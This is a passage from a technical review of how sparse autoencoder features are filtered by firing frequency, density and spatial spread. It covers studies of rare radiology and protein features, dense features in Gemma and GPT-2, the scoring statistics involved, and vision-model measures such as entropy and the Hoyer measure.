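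A floor of 1 in 10,000 was reasonable for that SAE because it separated two distinct groups of features, and the lower group had no apparent use. That floor is harder to justify now that training methods have changed. TopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty, and AuxK trains features that have stopped firing. Zeng and colleagues found that only 29% of the features in an ordinary ReLU SAE fired at least once, compared with 97% in a TopK SAE at the same layer with the same dictionary size.

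That improvement concerns silent features, and a TopK SAE could still have a cluster of rare, near-identical ones. A researcher can check by plotting firing frequencies on a logarithmic scale, looking for a separate low-frequency group, and comparing the encoder directions of the features in it. If there is no such group, the 2023 result gives little reason to treat a rare feature as noise. The cluster in that result also depended on the setup. The same training settings produced few ultra-low-frequency features on a two-layer model, where the SAE also read different activations.

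### Rare features with clear meanings

The best evidence against a frequency floor comes from *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025). Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues trained an SAE on MAIRA-2, a model that drafts reports on chest X-rays. They set no frequency floor, and they explained and scored every feature for which they could collect enough examples, which was 16,299 out of 16,384.

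A feature's firing frequency showed no correlation with its detection F1. One of the best features fired on only 159 of 500,000 token positions (0.03%) and had an F1 of 0.97. Its explanation was "Elevation of the hemidiaphragm", meaning that one half of the diaphragm sits too high. In this SAE, 256 of 16,384 features are active per position, so the average feature fires on 1.6% of positions, about 49 times as often as this one.

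Other features with high scores were almost as rare. One for surgical clips fired on 416 positions and had an F1 of 0.96. Another, for the exact position of a central line (a tube in a large vein), fired on 420 and had an F1 of 0.92. Requiring features to fire on at least 0.1% of positions, or 500, would remove all three. It probably wouldn't raise the average score much either. In the whole dictionary, 46% of features had an F1 below 0.5 and only 1.8% were above 0.75, and a filter on a statistic unrelated to the score can't separate the low-scoring features from the high-scoring ones.

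The hemidiaphragm feature also has a near-duplicate, since a second feature received the same explanation. When an SAE splits one concept across several features, each fires less often than a single feature for the concept would. A frequency floor can then remove all of them, even though the single feature would have passed.

Rarity did matter for steering, where researchers add a feature's direction to the model's activations to change what it writes. Among 50 features with an F1 above 0.85, those that fired more often tended to produce more of the intended change (a rank correlation of 0.40). This is some reason to prefer frequent features for steering, even though frequency didn't predict explanation scores.

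The protein evidence supports the same conclusion, but more weakly. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, a language model was given four windows of protein sequence where a feature fired and one intruder, and had to pick the intruder. A feature passed if the model was right at least half the time, against 20% for guessing. The experimenters first tested a high-frequency band and report, without giving a count, that almost no feature there was clearly interpretable. In the 20th to 60th percentiles of frequency, which are still above the rarest features, 17 of 141 passed.

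Frequency may not be the only reason for the difference, because the researchers chose the lower band after seeing that their method for ranking features worked better there. The language model judge also recognised mostly the type of amino acid. A simple rule that compared only the amino acids in each window found the intruder slightly more often than the judge did (36% against 34%).

The checks against biological databases are more convincing because they don't depend on that judge. Ten of the 17 features that passed fired on only a small share of the occurrences of their preferred amino acid. Database annotations supported the specific context in the explanation for nine of these ten, compared with two of the six testable features that responded to their amino acid more generally. One of the ten fires on histidine in a short sequence found in kinases, a family of enzymes. The corpus contained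 only 23 of these sequences, and the feature fired on nine. In a somewhat smaller corpus, the feature might have failed the ten-protein minimum.

Larger dictionaries add some indirect support. Paulo and colleagues found higher explanation scores in SAEs with more features, even though those features are usually rarer. At layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, for example, the average feature frequency is about 0.2% in the SAE with 16,000 features and 0.04% in the one with 131,000. This comparison covers only features with enough examples to score, so it doesn't apply to the rarest ones.

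Whether a feature counts as rare also depends on the text. At least 15% of the larger SAE's features would fail a 200-firing minimum on the web text but pass it on text closer to the SAE's training data. In the smaller SAE, only about 10% of features would fail that minimum on the web text. Among features active enough to score, the choice of corpus hardly affected detection scores, with medians of 0.74 on the web text and 0.76 on the other corpus.

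### Training an SAE on a rare subject

An ordinary SAE may have no feature for a rare concept. Templeton and colleagues suggested that an SAE might need a billion features to reliably capture a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, tried an approach that needs less compute. They changed the training text to make the concept common.

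For physics, they started with a seed of 9,200 tokens from physics papers and searched a large web corpus for similar passages. They then continued training a general SAE with 16,384 features on the resulting 13.9 million tokens. For comparison, they continued training the same SAE on the full web corpus.

For each feature, they then took the ten tokens it most strongly promotes in the language model's output. The specialised SAE covered a larger share of the rare tokens in physics papers than the general one, and many of these were physics terms. This test measures what the features promote, so it doesn't show whether each one has a clear explanation.

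A second experiment gives more direct evidence that such features are useful. A classifier had learned to rely partly on gender when guessing people's professions from their biographies. The experimenters removed gender-related features from its computation. When they used specialised SAEs, built from text retrieved using only five example biographies, accuracy for the worst-performing group improved by 12.5%.

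Muhamed and colleagues also changed the training loss so that unusual examples count for more. An ordinary SAE minimises the average loss over a batch, which a few badly reconstructed rare examples hardly affect. The *tilted* loss is

$$\tilde{L}(t) = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} e^{\,t L_i}\right)$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on example $i$, $B$ is the batch size and $t$ sets the strength of the tilt. Near $t = 0$ this is the average, and as $t$ grows it approaches the largest loss in the batch. For losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5, the average is 2, but the tilted loss is about 3.7 at $t = 1$ and 4.9 at $t = 10$. The SAE then has more to gain from reconstructing the unusual example. In exchange for covering more rare concepts, the resulting features give less precise control over each one.

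These experiments show that rare concepts can have usable features if the SAE is trained on enough relevant text, but not that the rare features of a general SAE are usually meaningful.

### When a high score rests on few examples

A rare feature may score highly because its test was easy. The hemidiaphragm feature is a good example because Bouzid and colleagues took more care than most. They divided the data by patient, so no patient's reports were used both to explain the feature and to test the explanation. About 80 of the feature's 159 firings should be in the test data. They tested only on the strongest fifth, which leaves about 16 if that means a fifth of the firings.

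With 16 positive examples, an F1 of 0.97 corresponds to a single mistake. Even a perfect result would leave some uncertainty. If an explanation correctly identifies all $k$ positive examples, the 95% lower bound on its true recall $r$ (the share of firings it would catch) follows from

$$r^k = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r = 0.05^{1/k}$$

For 4 examples the bound is 47%, for 16 it is 83%, and for 100 it is 97%.

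Luck is a serious problem only at the low end of this range. A scorer that guesses at random on four positive and four negative examples gets all eight right once in 256 attempts, so among 5,000 features tested this way, about 20 would have perfect scores by chance. With 16 of each, the same scorer would make at most one mistake about once in 130 million attempts, so random guessing can't explain the hemidiaphragm result.

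Similar examples are harder to rule out. Suppose a feature fires only on one licence notice, which appears ten times in the corpus, so the feature passes a ten-example minimum. The explainer gets some of the copies and the scorer gets the others. The explanation "software licence notices" can then get a perfect score, although nobody has tested it on any other notice and the feature may have memorised that one passage.

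This is unlikely for the hemidiaphragm feature, since the 500,000 positions were drawn at random from 34.7 million and average about three per report. The 159 firings must therefore come from many reports. But radiologists use stock phrases, and a feature that responds to the wording would score as well as one that represents the condition. The sample also came from the SAE's own training data, so the score doesn't show how the feature behaves on reports outside that data.

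The use of random negative examples is another weakness. Paulo and colleagues point out that most features fire on less than 0.1% of the data, so random negatives rarely contain the token that activates the feature. The test then can't distinguish a feature that needs a particular context from one that fires on that token everywhere, and a vague explanation can pass because few negatives resemble the positives.

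Tests with equal numbers of positives and negatives also hide how often an explanation would be wrong on ordinary text. If an explanation has recall $r$ and wrongly predicts a firing on a share $a$ of inactive positions, the share of its predictions that are correct is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{f r}{f r + (1-f)a}$$

With a recall of 97% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, precision is 99% in a balanced test, where $f$ is one half. On ordinary data, it would be 61% for a feature of average frequency in the radiology SAE and only 3% for one as rare as the hemidiaphragm feature. A test with 100 negatives can't exclude a 1% false-alarm rate, because even if it produces no false alarms, the true rate could be as high as 3%. Lowering that limit to the hemidiaphragm feature's frequency would take almost 10,000 negatives.

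### Getting more and better examples

Running the model on more text is the simplest remedy, and it doesn't require generating more explanations. For a feature that fires once per 100,000 tokens, running about 16 million tokens gives a 95% chance of finding the 140 activating snippets that Paulo and colleagues use, if each firing gives a separate snippet. The radiology study had plenty of examples of the hemidiaphragm feature, which should fire about 11,000 times in the full 34.7 million positions.

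For still rarer features, targeted text is more efficient. If a concept appears in one token per million, but only within 1% of documents, it appears in one token per 10,000 inside those documents. Finding those documents with a search would cut the text needed by a factor of 100. A feature's frequency in targeted text differs from its frequency in ordinary text, so a researcher needs to record both.

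A narrow search can find text that is similar in the wrong way. When Muhamed and colleagues selected text by matching keywords, their SAE performed reasonably well on physics papers but much worse on physics questions and instructions. Selecting by meaning worked better on both. Repeated training on the seed text improved results on the papers but worsened them on the questions and instructions, probably because the SAE had learned the seed's format. A probe corpus carries the same risk, since the explainer may describe the source's format if all the examples come from one source.

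The filter has to remove duplicate passages before it counts contexts. In the licence example, this would leave one distinct context, so the feature would correctly fail the minimum. Exact matching misses copies that differ in a date or a name, so near-duplicates need to count as one context too.

Harder negatives make the test more informative without thousands of extra examples. *Automated Interpretability*, the package page for Delphi, describes an option that searches for inactive passages similar in meaning to the active ones. For the hemidiaphragm feature, good negatives would be inactive reports that mention a normal hemidiaphragm or describe the elevated one in other words.

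The examples used to test an explanation should also come from different documents, patients or proteins than those used to write it, which quickly uses up the examples of a rare feature. In the Boltz-1 study, removing the proteins that the explainer had seen changed none of the results. Broader exclusions left two of the 17 features with too little data to test and put a third feature below the threshold for support.

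## Removing near-constant features: training artefacts or signals the model always needs

Dense features fire on a large share of positions, so they provide more examples than any explainer could use. Researchers remove them anyway because their explanations come out vague or wrong, and because many suspected that these features were accidents of training. Work from 2025 gives good evidence that at least some of them are not, but more than half of the dense features in the most thorough study still have no explanation.

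### Where the cutoff falls

A feature is usually classed as near-constant if it fires on at least 10% of tokens. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) uses this cutoff as its definition and cites earlier reports of features that fire on 10% to 50% of tokens.

Moving the cutoff within that range can change everything. Gao and colleagues looked by hand at the densest features in several SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small. They kept finding the same four, however they had trained the SAE:

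- a feature that fires more and more towards the end of the context, active on about 40% of tokens
- a feature that fires more towards the beginning, active on about 35%
- a feature for the first token, active on about 30%
- a feature for repetitive text, such as lists of dates or chess moves, active on about 20%

A 10% cutoff removes all four of these, and a 50% cutoff removes none.

A 1% cutoff would remove many features that are not near-constant. In the chest X-ray SAE of Bouzid and colleagues, the average feature fires on 1.6% of positions and would be removed. A 10% cutoff has the same problem in the vision SAE whose average feature fires on 20% of patches. A cutoff picks out features that fire unusually often only if it is well above the SAE's mean firing frequency (its L0 divided by its dictionary size).

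### Why the usual pipeline fails on dense features

The strongest examples of a dense feature are often a poor guide to its other firings. The first-token feature in GPT-2 typically has a value between 14.6 and 14.8 on the first token of a text. Gao and colleagues used contexts of 64 tokens, so first tokens make up 1.6% of positions, but the feature fires on about 30%. Roughly 19 out of 20 firings are therefore weaker ones on later tokens. Gao and colleagues saw no pattern in these and suspect interference from the first-token direction. An explainer that works from the strongest examples would write "first token of the text", which is correct for those examples but wrong for nearly all the other firings.

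The explainer gets 32-token snippets with no indication of whether they came from the start or the end of a context, so the top examples for the early- and late-position features look like a random assortment of text.

Near-constant features are also hard to score, because a detection test needs snippets in which the feature never fires. A feature that fires on 10% of tokens is active in most random snippets. At 30%, if firings were independent, only about 1 in 90,000 snippets of 32 tokens would have no firings, and finding ten would take about 29 million tokens. Real firings cluster, so more snippets without firings exist than this estimate implies, but they may all come from one kind of text. Fuzzing avoids the shortage because it tests individual tokens within a snippet.

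A dense feature can also score highly without being interpretable. Gao and colleagues tried a method that needs little compute and explains features with short token patterns. It did well on their densest SAE, in which the average feature fires on 25% of tokens, because almost any pattern correctly predicts a feature that is nearly always on. Yet they informally judged features in SAEs this dense to be noticeably less interpretable. A dense feature's score, whether low or high, therefore doesn't show whether the feature means anything.

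### Retraining without the dense directions

Sun and colleagues say the origin of dense features was an open question before their work, and cite Chen and Batson's 2025 note *Interpretable dense features* as one of the earlier discussions. Sun and colleagues' main experiment tests whether the training procedure produces dense features regardless of what the activations contain.

They trained an SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, the last layer of a small Google language model, and measured how often each feature fired over 100 million tokens. They then zeroed the part of every activation vector that lay in the subspace spanned by the dense features (all linear combinations of their directions) and trained a new SAE on what was left. As a control, they did the same with an equal number of non-dense features. They ran the experiment with dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 features.

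After the dense subspace was removed, the new SAE learned almost no dense features, while the control SAE still learned many. If the training procedure alone could create dense features, it should have created them from the remaining activations too. The number of dense features settles within about 100,000 steps, and longer training doesn't remove them.

So dense features depend on something in the model's activations. The experiment doesn't show that each one represents a single meaningful quantity, since an SAE might assign a dense feature to any large, frequently used direction to reduce its reconstruction error. The control matched the number of features removed, but directions used on more than 10% of tokens probably account for much more of the variance than an equal number of rarely used ones. A control that removed the same amount of variance would be a stricter test.

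### Features in opposite pairs

Many dense features come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. Sun and colleagues measure this with an antipodality score. With $e_i$ for the encoder direction of feature $i$ and $d_i$ for its decoder direction, the score is

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\; \cos(e_i, e_j)\cdot\cos(d_i, d_j)$$

If another feature's encoder and decoder both point opposite to this feature's, both cosines are close to −1 and the score, which is their product, is close to 1. Two identical features would also score close to 1, but Sun and colleagues found that the high scores came from opposites. Most features that fire on more than 30% of tokens score above 0.9. The same trend appears in GPT-2 and Gemma 2, and in TopK SAEs as well as JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate activation threshold for each feature.

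An SAE might need such pairs because activation values can't be negative. To represent a quantity that varies both above and below its middle value, it would need one feature that is active above the middle and another that is active below. Sun and colleagues favour this reading, in which the two features together represent one line through activation space.

Gao and colleagues had noticed opposite pairs earlier but interpreted them differently. In GPT-2, the first-token and repetition features each always seemed to have an opposite, and the less active feature in each pair looked uninterpretable. The researchers guessed that optimisation had failed and that the less active feature cancelled false activations of the other.

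The two readings lead to different predictions, because one feature can cancel another only when both are active. If the two encoder directions are exactly opposite, the pre-activations are $w \cdot x + b_1$ and $-w \cdot x + b_2$, which sum to $b_1 + b_2$ on every input. If that sum is zero or less, the two features can never fire together, so neither can cancel the other. Counting the positions where both are active would show which reading is correct for a given pair.

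The antipodality score favours the signed-line reading for the pairs in Sun and colleagues. A feature that cancels another has to fire on the same inputs, so the two would normally have similar encoders and opposite decoders, and the product of their encoder and decoder similarities would be negative. Gao and colleagues mention only the decoder directions, so their pairs could be of either kind.

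### What dense features track

Sun and colleagues next examined the dense features of Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, across the layers of Gemma 2 2B. They sorted the features into six classes, with an automated test for each class.

| Class | Test for membership | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Rank correlation stronger than 0.4 (positive or negative) with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the start of the text | Sentence and paragraph position before layer 10; position in the text at all depths |
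| Context-binding | More than 75% of changed continuations follow the direction of steering | Middle layers |
| Nullspace | More than 20% of the encoder vector lies in the ten directions that affect the next-token scores least | Prominent in the last layers |
| Alphabet | At least 90 of the 100 tokens it most promotes, or most suppresses, start with the same character | Dense only in the last layer |
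| Meaningful-word | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb predicts firing with an AUC above 0.75 | Mostly early layers |
| Principal-component | Cosine similarity above 0.75 with the direction of greatest variance | One opposite pair, found consistently |

Sun and colleagues chose these rough cutoffs for illustration. A few features passed two tests and were classed using a fixed order of priority.

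To identify position features, the experimenters ran 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens through the model and measured how far each activation vector extends along a feature's direction, even where the feature was below its threshold. The correlation cutoff of 0.4 is lenient, since at that level position accounts for only 16% of the variance in the ranks. A check on one paragraph feature is more convincing. The feature didn't respond to extra line breaks that the experimenters inserted for formatting, so it seems to track real paragraphs. A model also has good reason to keep position information available everywhere. For example, the length of a sentence so far helps predict a full stop.

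Nullspace features are harder to interpret because they lie in directions that have almost no direct effect on which token comes next. They can still affect the prediction indirectly through RMSNorm, which divides the activation vector by a measure of its size before the model computes its scores for the next token. A large component in an otherwise unused direction makes the vector longer, so the division shrinks everything else. The scores then move closer together, which makes the prediction less certain, or higher in *entropy*.

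The tests support this mechanism for some nullspace features. Sun and colleagues removed the information along one feature direction at a time and measured the change in entropy. Several nullspace features produced much larger changes than 50 randomly chosen features. Removing the direction of the most influential pair lowered the entropy, but by much less with the RMSNorm division held fixed. Other nullspace features had hardly any effect, and their function is unknown.

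In layer 25, only about 0.4% of features are in the nullspace class, but 75% of those are dense, and they make up 40% of all dense features in the layer. An explainer has little evidence for interpreting them, because the model's uncertainty about the next token has no fixed connection with the subject of the text, and the tokens these features promote are mostly rare in the training data.

**Alphabet features** promote or suppress next tokens that begin with a particular letter. Layer 25 has 114 of them, and the 21 that are dense make up 20% of the layer's dense features. A 10% cutoff would delete the feature for "R", which fires on 16% of tokens, but keep a more specific one for "Br", which fires on 0.6%, even though both do the same kind of job. The text on which alphabet features fire may have nothing visible in common, but a list of the tokens they promote makes their meaning obvious.

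In early layers, many dense features respond to content words, as opposed to words such as "the" or "in". The test predicts whether a feature fires from whether the token is a content word. Because this predictor is binary, the AUC is the average of two shares: the share of tokens where the feature fires that are content words, and the share of tokens where it does not fire that are not content words. Many features reach about 0.8, where chance is 0.5. In one pair from layer 2, one feature fires on meaning-heavy words and the other on function words and proper nouns, as one would expect if the two were opposite ends of a single line.

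The principal-component label is the least informative. Features in this class reconstruct the direction in which the activations vary most, but Sun and colleagues couldn't readily say what that direction means.

### Features whose meaning changes with the document

Context-binding features are the clearest example of why an ordinary explanation can fail. They fire on long runs of tokens whose subject changes from one document to the next. Features 7541 and 2009, for example, are an opposite pair in layer 12. In one document, 7541 fires on facts about a casino and 2009 on passages about the search for a buyer. In another, 7541 fires on healthcare and 2009 on a press conference. Sun and colleagues suggest that the direction may work like a register that marks which of the document's main topics is current.

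Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, was asked to explain feature 7541 from five examples at a time. When all five came from the same document, the explanations named specific subjects, such as the *Beautiful Creatures* book series or the band Greta Van Fleet. When they came from different documents, the explanations were generic, describing something like lists of related items. A standard pipeline draws its examples from many documents, which is good practice for most features but leads to generic explanations for this one.

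Specific explanations from a single document don't prove much alone, since five examples of almost any feature will share a topic if they come from the same text. A steering experiment therefore tested whether a feature's direction affects what the model writes. The experimenters gave Gemma 2 2B a text of at least 400 tokens and had it write three continuations: one without steering and one steered towards each feature of a pair. To steer, they removed both features' directions and added the chosen one back at twice the strength it had reached earlier in that text. Gemini then judged whether each continuation was closer to the passages on which the first feature had fired or to those of the second, or whether this was unclear.

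For features 7541 and 2009, Gemini labelled 4% of the outputs unclear when the comparison passages came from the same text and 71% when they came from other texts. Across the eleven pairs with the best steering results, the share labelled unclear was 2–5% with passages from the same text and 53–80% with passages from other texts.

Part of this gap would appear even if the features had no special connection to context, because a continuation about a casino resembles neither a passage on healthcare nor one on a press conference. The direction of the changes is better evidence. Under steering, some continuations switched from one side of the pair to the other, and a pair entered this class only if more than 75% of these switches went the intended way. If steering merely disturbed the text, about half would go that way. One layer 13 pair reached 81.5%.

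Such a feature could still have one fixed meaning that is too abstract for the judge to name, and Sun and colleagues say they can't rule this out. Either way, a short description written from scattered examples will be poor, and its poor score is not evidence that the model doesn't use the feature.

### The case for getting rid of them

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a method that prevents most dense features from forming, which leaves few to filter. They wanted to prevent them because high-frequency features often seem uninterpretable. In the SAEs for which they broke explanation scores down by firing frequency, scores fell as frequency rose, at every sparsity level.

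The standard sparsity penalty for JumpReLU SAEs depends only on the average firing frequency of the features. If an SAE has 100 features with an average frequency of 1%, the penalty is the same whether each feature fires on 1% of tokens or two fire on 50% and the others never fire. Smith and colleagues added a term that grows with the square of each feature's frequency. In this example, the sum of squares is 0.01 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so the added term is fifty times as large in the second. A setting determines the frequency at which the squared term dominates, and they chose it to suppress features that fire on more than about 10% of tokens.

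They tested this on SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on a layer of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The penalty eliminated most high-frequency features and left the rest of the frequency distribution much the same. Reconstruction was slightly worse than with the standard penalty at the same L0, but still compared well with TopK SAEs. The plain average of the explanation scores showed no clear pattern. When they weighted each feature's score by how often it fires, the new SAEs tended to do better than the standard ones, although Gated SAEs scored best at low L0.

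If dense features were indispensable, removing them should have done more damage than this. Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that they explained fewer than half of the dense features they studied, and they suspect that some of the rest are noisy collections of sparse features rather than dense signals. Even where the underlying signals are real, individual features may not match them. When several signals are present on most tokens, an SAE can reconstruct them equally well from features that mix them, and the sparsity penalty does little to separate them.

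### The objection to the penalty

A commenter on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the part of the DeepMind post that introduces the method, asked how anyone could know that these features aren't basis directions of a dense subspace. If the model uses several dimensions together on most inputs, the features that span them will fire often and look meaningless individually. A penalty could then force the SAE to split them into features that fire less often, which might improve explanation scores while making the SAE a less accurate account of the model. The commenter also found it arbitrary to penalise the spread of frequencies, because this has no rationale comparable to that of the ordinary sparsity loss, which relates to the length of the shortest description of the activations.

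The original post had already raised the first worry, that the penalty might simply split one uninterpretable feature into several rarer ones that are just as uninterpretable. In the replies, one team member said it was quite plausible that something like this was happening. Another responded to the charge of arbitrariness by pointing out that machine learning has often progressed through improvised training methods, provided that the evaluation measures what people care about. The commenter accepted this but replied that automated explanation scores don't reliably measure what people care about.

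A later paper, *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues, 2025), bears on that last point because it encouraged frequent features, the opposite of what the DeepMind team did. At each training step, its SAE first ranks features by their overall activity in the batch, then selects active features only from the top group. On a layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model, this produced two to three times as many features active on more than 10% of tokens. Small sets of features often detected known concepts better, while reconstruction got modestly worse and explanation scores stayed about the same.

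The plain average score therefore barely changed when one team suppressed dense features and when another increased their number, so we can't use it to tell which team was right. The concept-detection result is weak evidence for keeping dense features, because Oozeer and colleagues trained on only 25 million tokens. Their SAEs also reconstructed the input much worse than ordinary SAEs did on artificial data with known features, which they attributed to unstable training.

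### Could the wrong L0 be the cause?

Some dense features may be mixtures that arise because the SAE has the wrong number of active features (L0). The evidence is clearest when L0 is too high. As L0 approaches the number of dimensions in the activation vector (768 in GPT-2 small), an SAE can do well by using the highest-variance directions on almost every input. Gao and colleagues found such solutions starting at an L0 of around 256, and especially at 512. Many dense features in such an SAE result from the high L0, and retraining with a lower L0 is a better remedy than filtering.

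An L0 that is too low may also cause trouble. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, trained SAEs on artificial data in which they knew every true feature. One experiment had 50 true features, with 11 active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered them all. With an L0 of 5, it mixed correlated features together, and the entries that should have tracked the most frequent features were damaged most. Training favours this mixing because it lowers the error. At an L0 of 5, the mixed dictionary had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the correct features. *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* describes the same pattern in another artificial setting, where reducing L0 from the correct value of 5 to 3 completely broke every entry that tracked one of the more frequent features.

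For a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the best L0 is about 200 to 250, and they find that most public SAEs have an L0 below 100. They don't claim that a low L0 causes dense features. But if they are right about L0, a dense feature in a typical public SAE might combine a real, common signal with fragments of others. Its explanation would be poor, but deleting it would also discard the real signal.

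Their smallest experiment is also a good argument against treating high frequency itself as a fault. It had five true features, each active on 40% of inputs, and an SAE with the correct L0 learned all five perfectly, but a filter that removes features active on more than 10% of inputs would have deleted them all.

The wrong L0 probably doesn't explain every dense feature. When Sun and colleagues compared SAEs on layer 12 with different L0 values and dictionary sizes, they found similar numbers of features aligned with the main direction of variance in all of them. They studied the other classes of dense feature at only one L0 per layer, so those classes could be more sensitive to L0.

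### What to do instead of deleting them

Dense features are few enough to examine one by one. In layer 25, the 21 alphabet features make up 20% of the dense features, so the layer has about 105 dense features among some 16,000. Sun and colleagues estimate that their experiments took about 30 hours on one graphics processor and that the language model judge cost less than $20.

The first thing to do is find opposite pairs and merge them. If features $a$ and $b$ have opposite decoder directions of equal length, then

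$$z_a d_a + z_b d_b \approx (z_a - z_b)\, d_a$$

so a single signed value, $z_a - z_b$, carries everything the pair adds to the reconstruction. Merging also helps with explanation. The explainer can see examples from both ends and describe the difference, and each end supplies the contrasting examples that random sampling rarely finds. Before merging, one should check that the encoders are opposite too and that the two features seldom fire together, since otherwise the pair may not be a single line.

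The next step is to compare the signed value with quantities that a snippet of text doesn't show, such as the distance from the start of the text, sentence or paragraph, the entropy of the model's prediction, and the part of speech of the current token. The projection onto the feature's direction, which Sun and colleagues used for position, is better for this than the activation value, which is zero wherever the feature is below its threshold. With millions of positions, even a trivial correlation will be statistically significant, so the size of the correlation should be judged against a baseline from a set of random sparse features. A list of the tokens that the feature promotes most and least will identify the alphabet features, and like the other checks it doesn't require a call to an explainer.

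A correlation doesn't show that the model uses the feature, so promising candidates need to be tested by intervention. For a feature that tracks entropy, a researcher can hold the activations constant along its direction and check whether entropy changes more than when the same is done for random features. For a feature that fires in long runs, it is better to steer within a single document and judge the result against passages from that document. The label should describe what the feature does, such as "marks the current topic", without naming a particular topic.

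For the features that remain unexplained, it helps to look for the same direction in SAEs with a different L0. If the direction disappears when L0 changes, it was probably a mixture. If it persists, it belongs in the dictionary with its frequency and the label "dense, unexplained", so that anyone who traces a model's output back to it can see that the feature exists.

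## Removing spatially diffuse features: no visible location, or evidence located elsewhere

A feature for a bird's beak fires on the few image patches that show a beak. Other features fire on nearly every patch of a photograph, or on a stretch of empty floor, so a language model asked what these patches have in common has little evidence to use. This is a reason to filter image-model features by location as well as by frequency. Some of the removed features may be noise, but others represent something with no location, such as the lighting, or respond to an object elsewhere in the picture.

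### What the explainer sees

Most vision pipelines show the explainer the images that activate a feature most, with some indication of where it fires. Ferrando and colleagues tried marking the location with masks, which hide every patch where the feature is off, and with heatmaps, which colour each patch by its activation. The choice of display affected accuracy in *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026), which asked GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model, which of two bird photographs would activate a feature more. The model was right 70.6% of the time when the example images had a coloured overlay, and 67.0% when they had outlines around the active patches.

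Both displays depend on a contrast between active and inactive patches. If a feature fires everywhere, the mask hides nothing and the heatmap is all one colour. The explainer then sees only a few whole photographs and has to guess what they share, which is often the main object.

There is some evidence that explainers make this mistake. Ferrando and colleagues compared explanations based on top images with those from their steering method, which uses no example images, for features in the vision encoder of InternVL3, an open vision-language model. They selected the 300 features whose explanations differed most, according to one score. For 125 of these, the steering explanation described a background and the one based on heatmaps described an animal. When masks were used instead of heatmaps, this happened for only 19. Because the 300 were selected for disagreement, these numbers don't show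 how common the mistake is in the whole dictionary.

Scoring can require a location too. One of their scores uses a segmentation model to mark the region that an explanation describes, then measures how well it overlaps with the patches where the feature fires. This works for "dog's ear", but a phrase like "dim lighting" doesn't pick out a region. To map the features of Gemma 3's encoder, they kept only those whose best explanation reached 0.2 on this score and 0.3 on another, which left about 5,000 of 7,690 living features. A threshold like this may unintentionally remove image-wide features.

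### Measuring spread on a grid

Suppose an image has $P$ patches, and a feature has activation $z_p$ on patch $p$. The simplest measure of spread is the share of active patches, and a second is the entropy of the activation map after dividing it by its total:

$$A = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\mathbf{1}[z_p>\tau], \qquad H = -\frac{1}{\log P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} q_p\log q_p, \qquad q_p = \frac{z_p}{\sum_r z_r}$$

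The entropy $H$ is 0 if one patch has all the activation and 1 if every patch has the same amount. The average of $A$ over the images where the feature fires is the quantity $s$ that links patch frequency to image frequency.

A third measure is the size of the largest connected region, found by keeping the patches above the map's own mean, grouping those that touch (including diagonally) and counting the patches in the biggest group. *Spatial Entropy as an Inductive Bias for Vision Transformers* (Peruzzo, Sangineto and colleagues, 2022) extracts regions this way to train image models. It penalises attention maps that break up into many small blobs, since a real object usually forms one or a few connected regions.

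The Hoyer measure is another option, and it runs in the opposite direction, from 0 for an even map to 1 for a single active patch:

$$\text{Hoyer}(z) = \frac{\sqrt{P}-\|z\|_1/\|z\|_2}{\sqrt{P}-1}$$

The table applies all four to small maps on a 4-by-4 grid. The total activation is 16 in every map.

| Map | Active share | Entropy | Largest region above the mean | Hoyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block: 4 on each patch of a 2-by-2 square | 25% | 0.50 | 4 of 4 patches | 0.67 |
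| Corners: 4 on each corner patch | 25% | 0.50 | 1 of 4 patches | 0.67 |
| Haze: 3.7 on each patch of the square, 0.1 on the rest | 100% | 0.63 | 4 of 4 patches | 0.61 |
| Frame: 1.33 on the 12 edge patches, 0 in the middle | 75% | 0.90 | 12 of 12 patches | 0.18 |
| Even: 1 on every patch | 100% | 1.00 | none | 0.00 |

The active share is the same for the haze and the even map, although the haze has 93% of its activation in one square. A higher cutoff $\tau$ would distinguish them. Entropy and the Hoyer measure distinguish them without a cutoff, but these measures do not depend on how the patches are arranged, so the block and the corners get identical values.

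The region count does separate the block from the corners, but real objects don't always form one region. In an example from Peruzzo and colleagues, a bear behind a tree makes two regions and its reflection in a river makes two more. The count also fails for the even map, which has no patch above its own mean.

A cutoff on entropy doesn't transfer between models with different numbers of patches. If a feature covers a share $a$ of the image evenly, then

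$$H = 1 + \frac{\log a}{\log P}$$

A feature that covers a quarter of the image has an entropy $H$ of 0.75 on the 256 patches of InternVL3's encoder and 0.83 on the 4,096 patches of Gemma 3's. A rule that removes features above 0.8 would therefore keep it in InternVL3 and remove it in Gemma 3. Converting the entropy to an effective share, $P^{H-1}$, avoids this inconsistency by giving 25% for both.

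The result also depends on the images. A feature for dogs' faces looks compact in street scenes and diffuse in close-ups, and the images that activate it most strongly may well be close-ups.

### Few studies use such a filter

No published SAE study appears to remove features by entropy or region size. The closest is the benchmark of Gu and colleagues, which tests explanations of SAE features from two image encoders, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. They excluded dead and dense features, then any feature with more than 20% of its activation on the background, defined as the area outside a box around the labelled object. They then sampled 1,000 of the remaining features at random.

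This rule tests where a feature fires, not how widely. A feature that responds only to the branch under a bird is compact but would fail. Most diffuse features would also fail, because a feature that fires evenly across the image can pass only if the box covers at least 80% of it.

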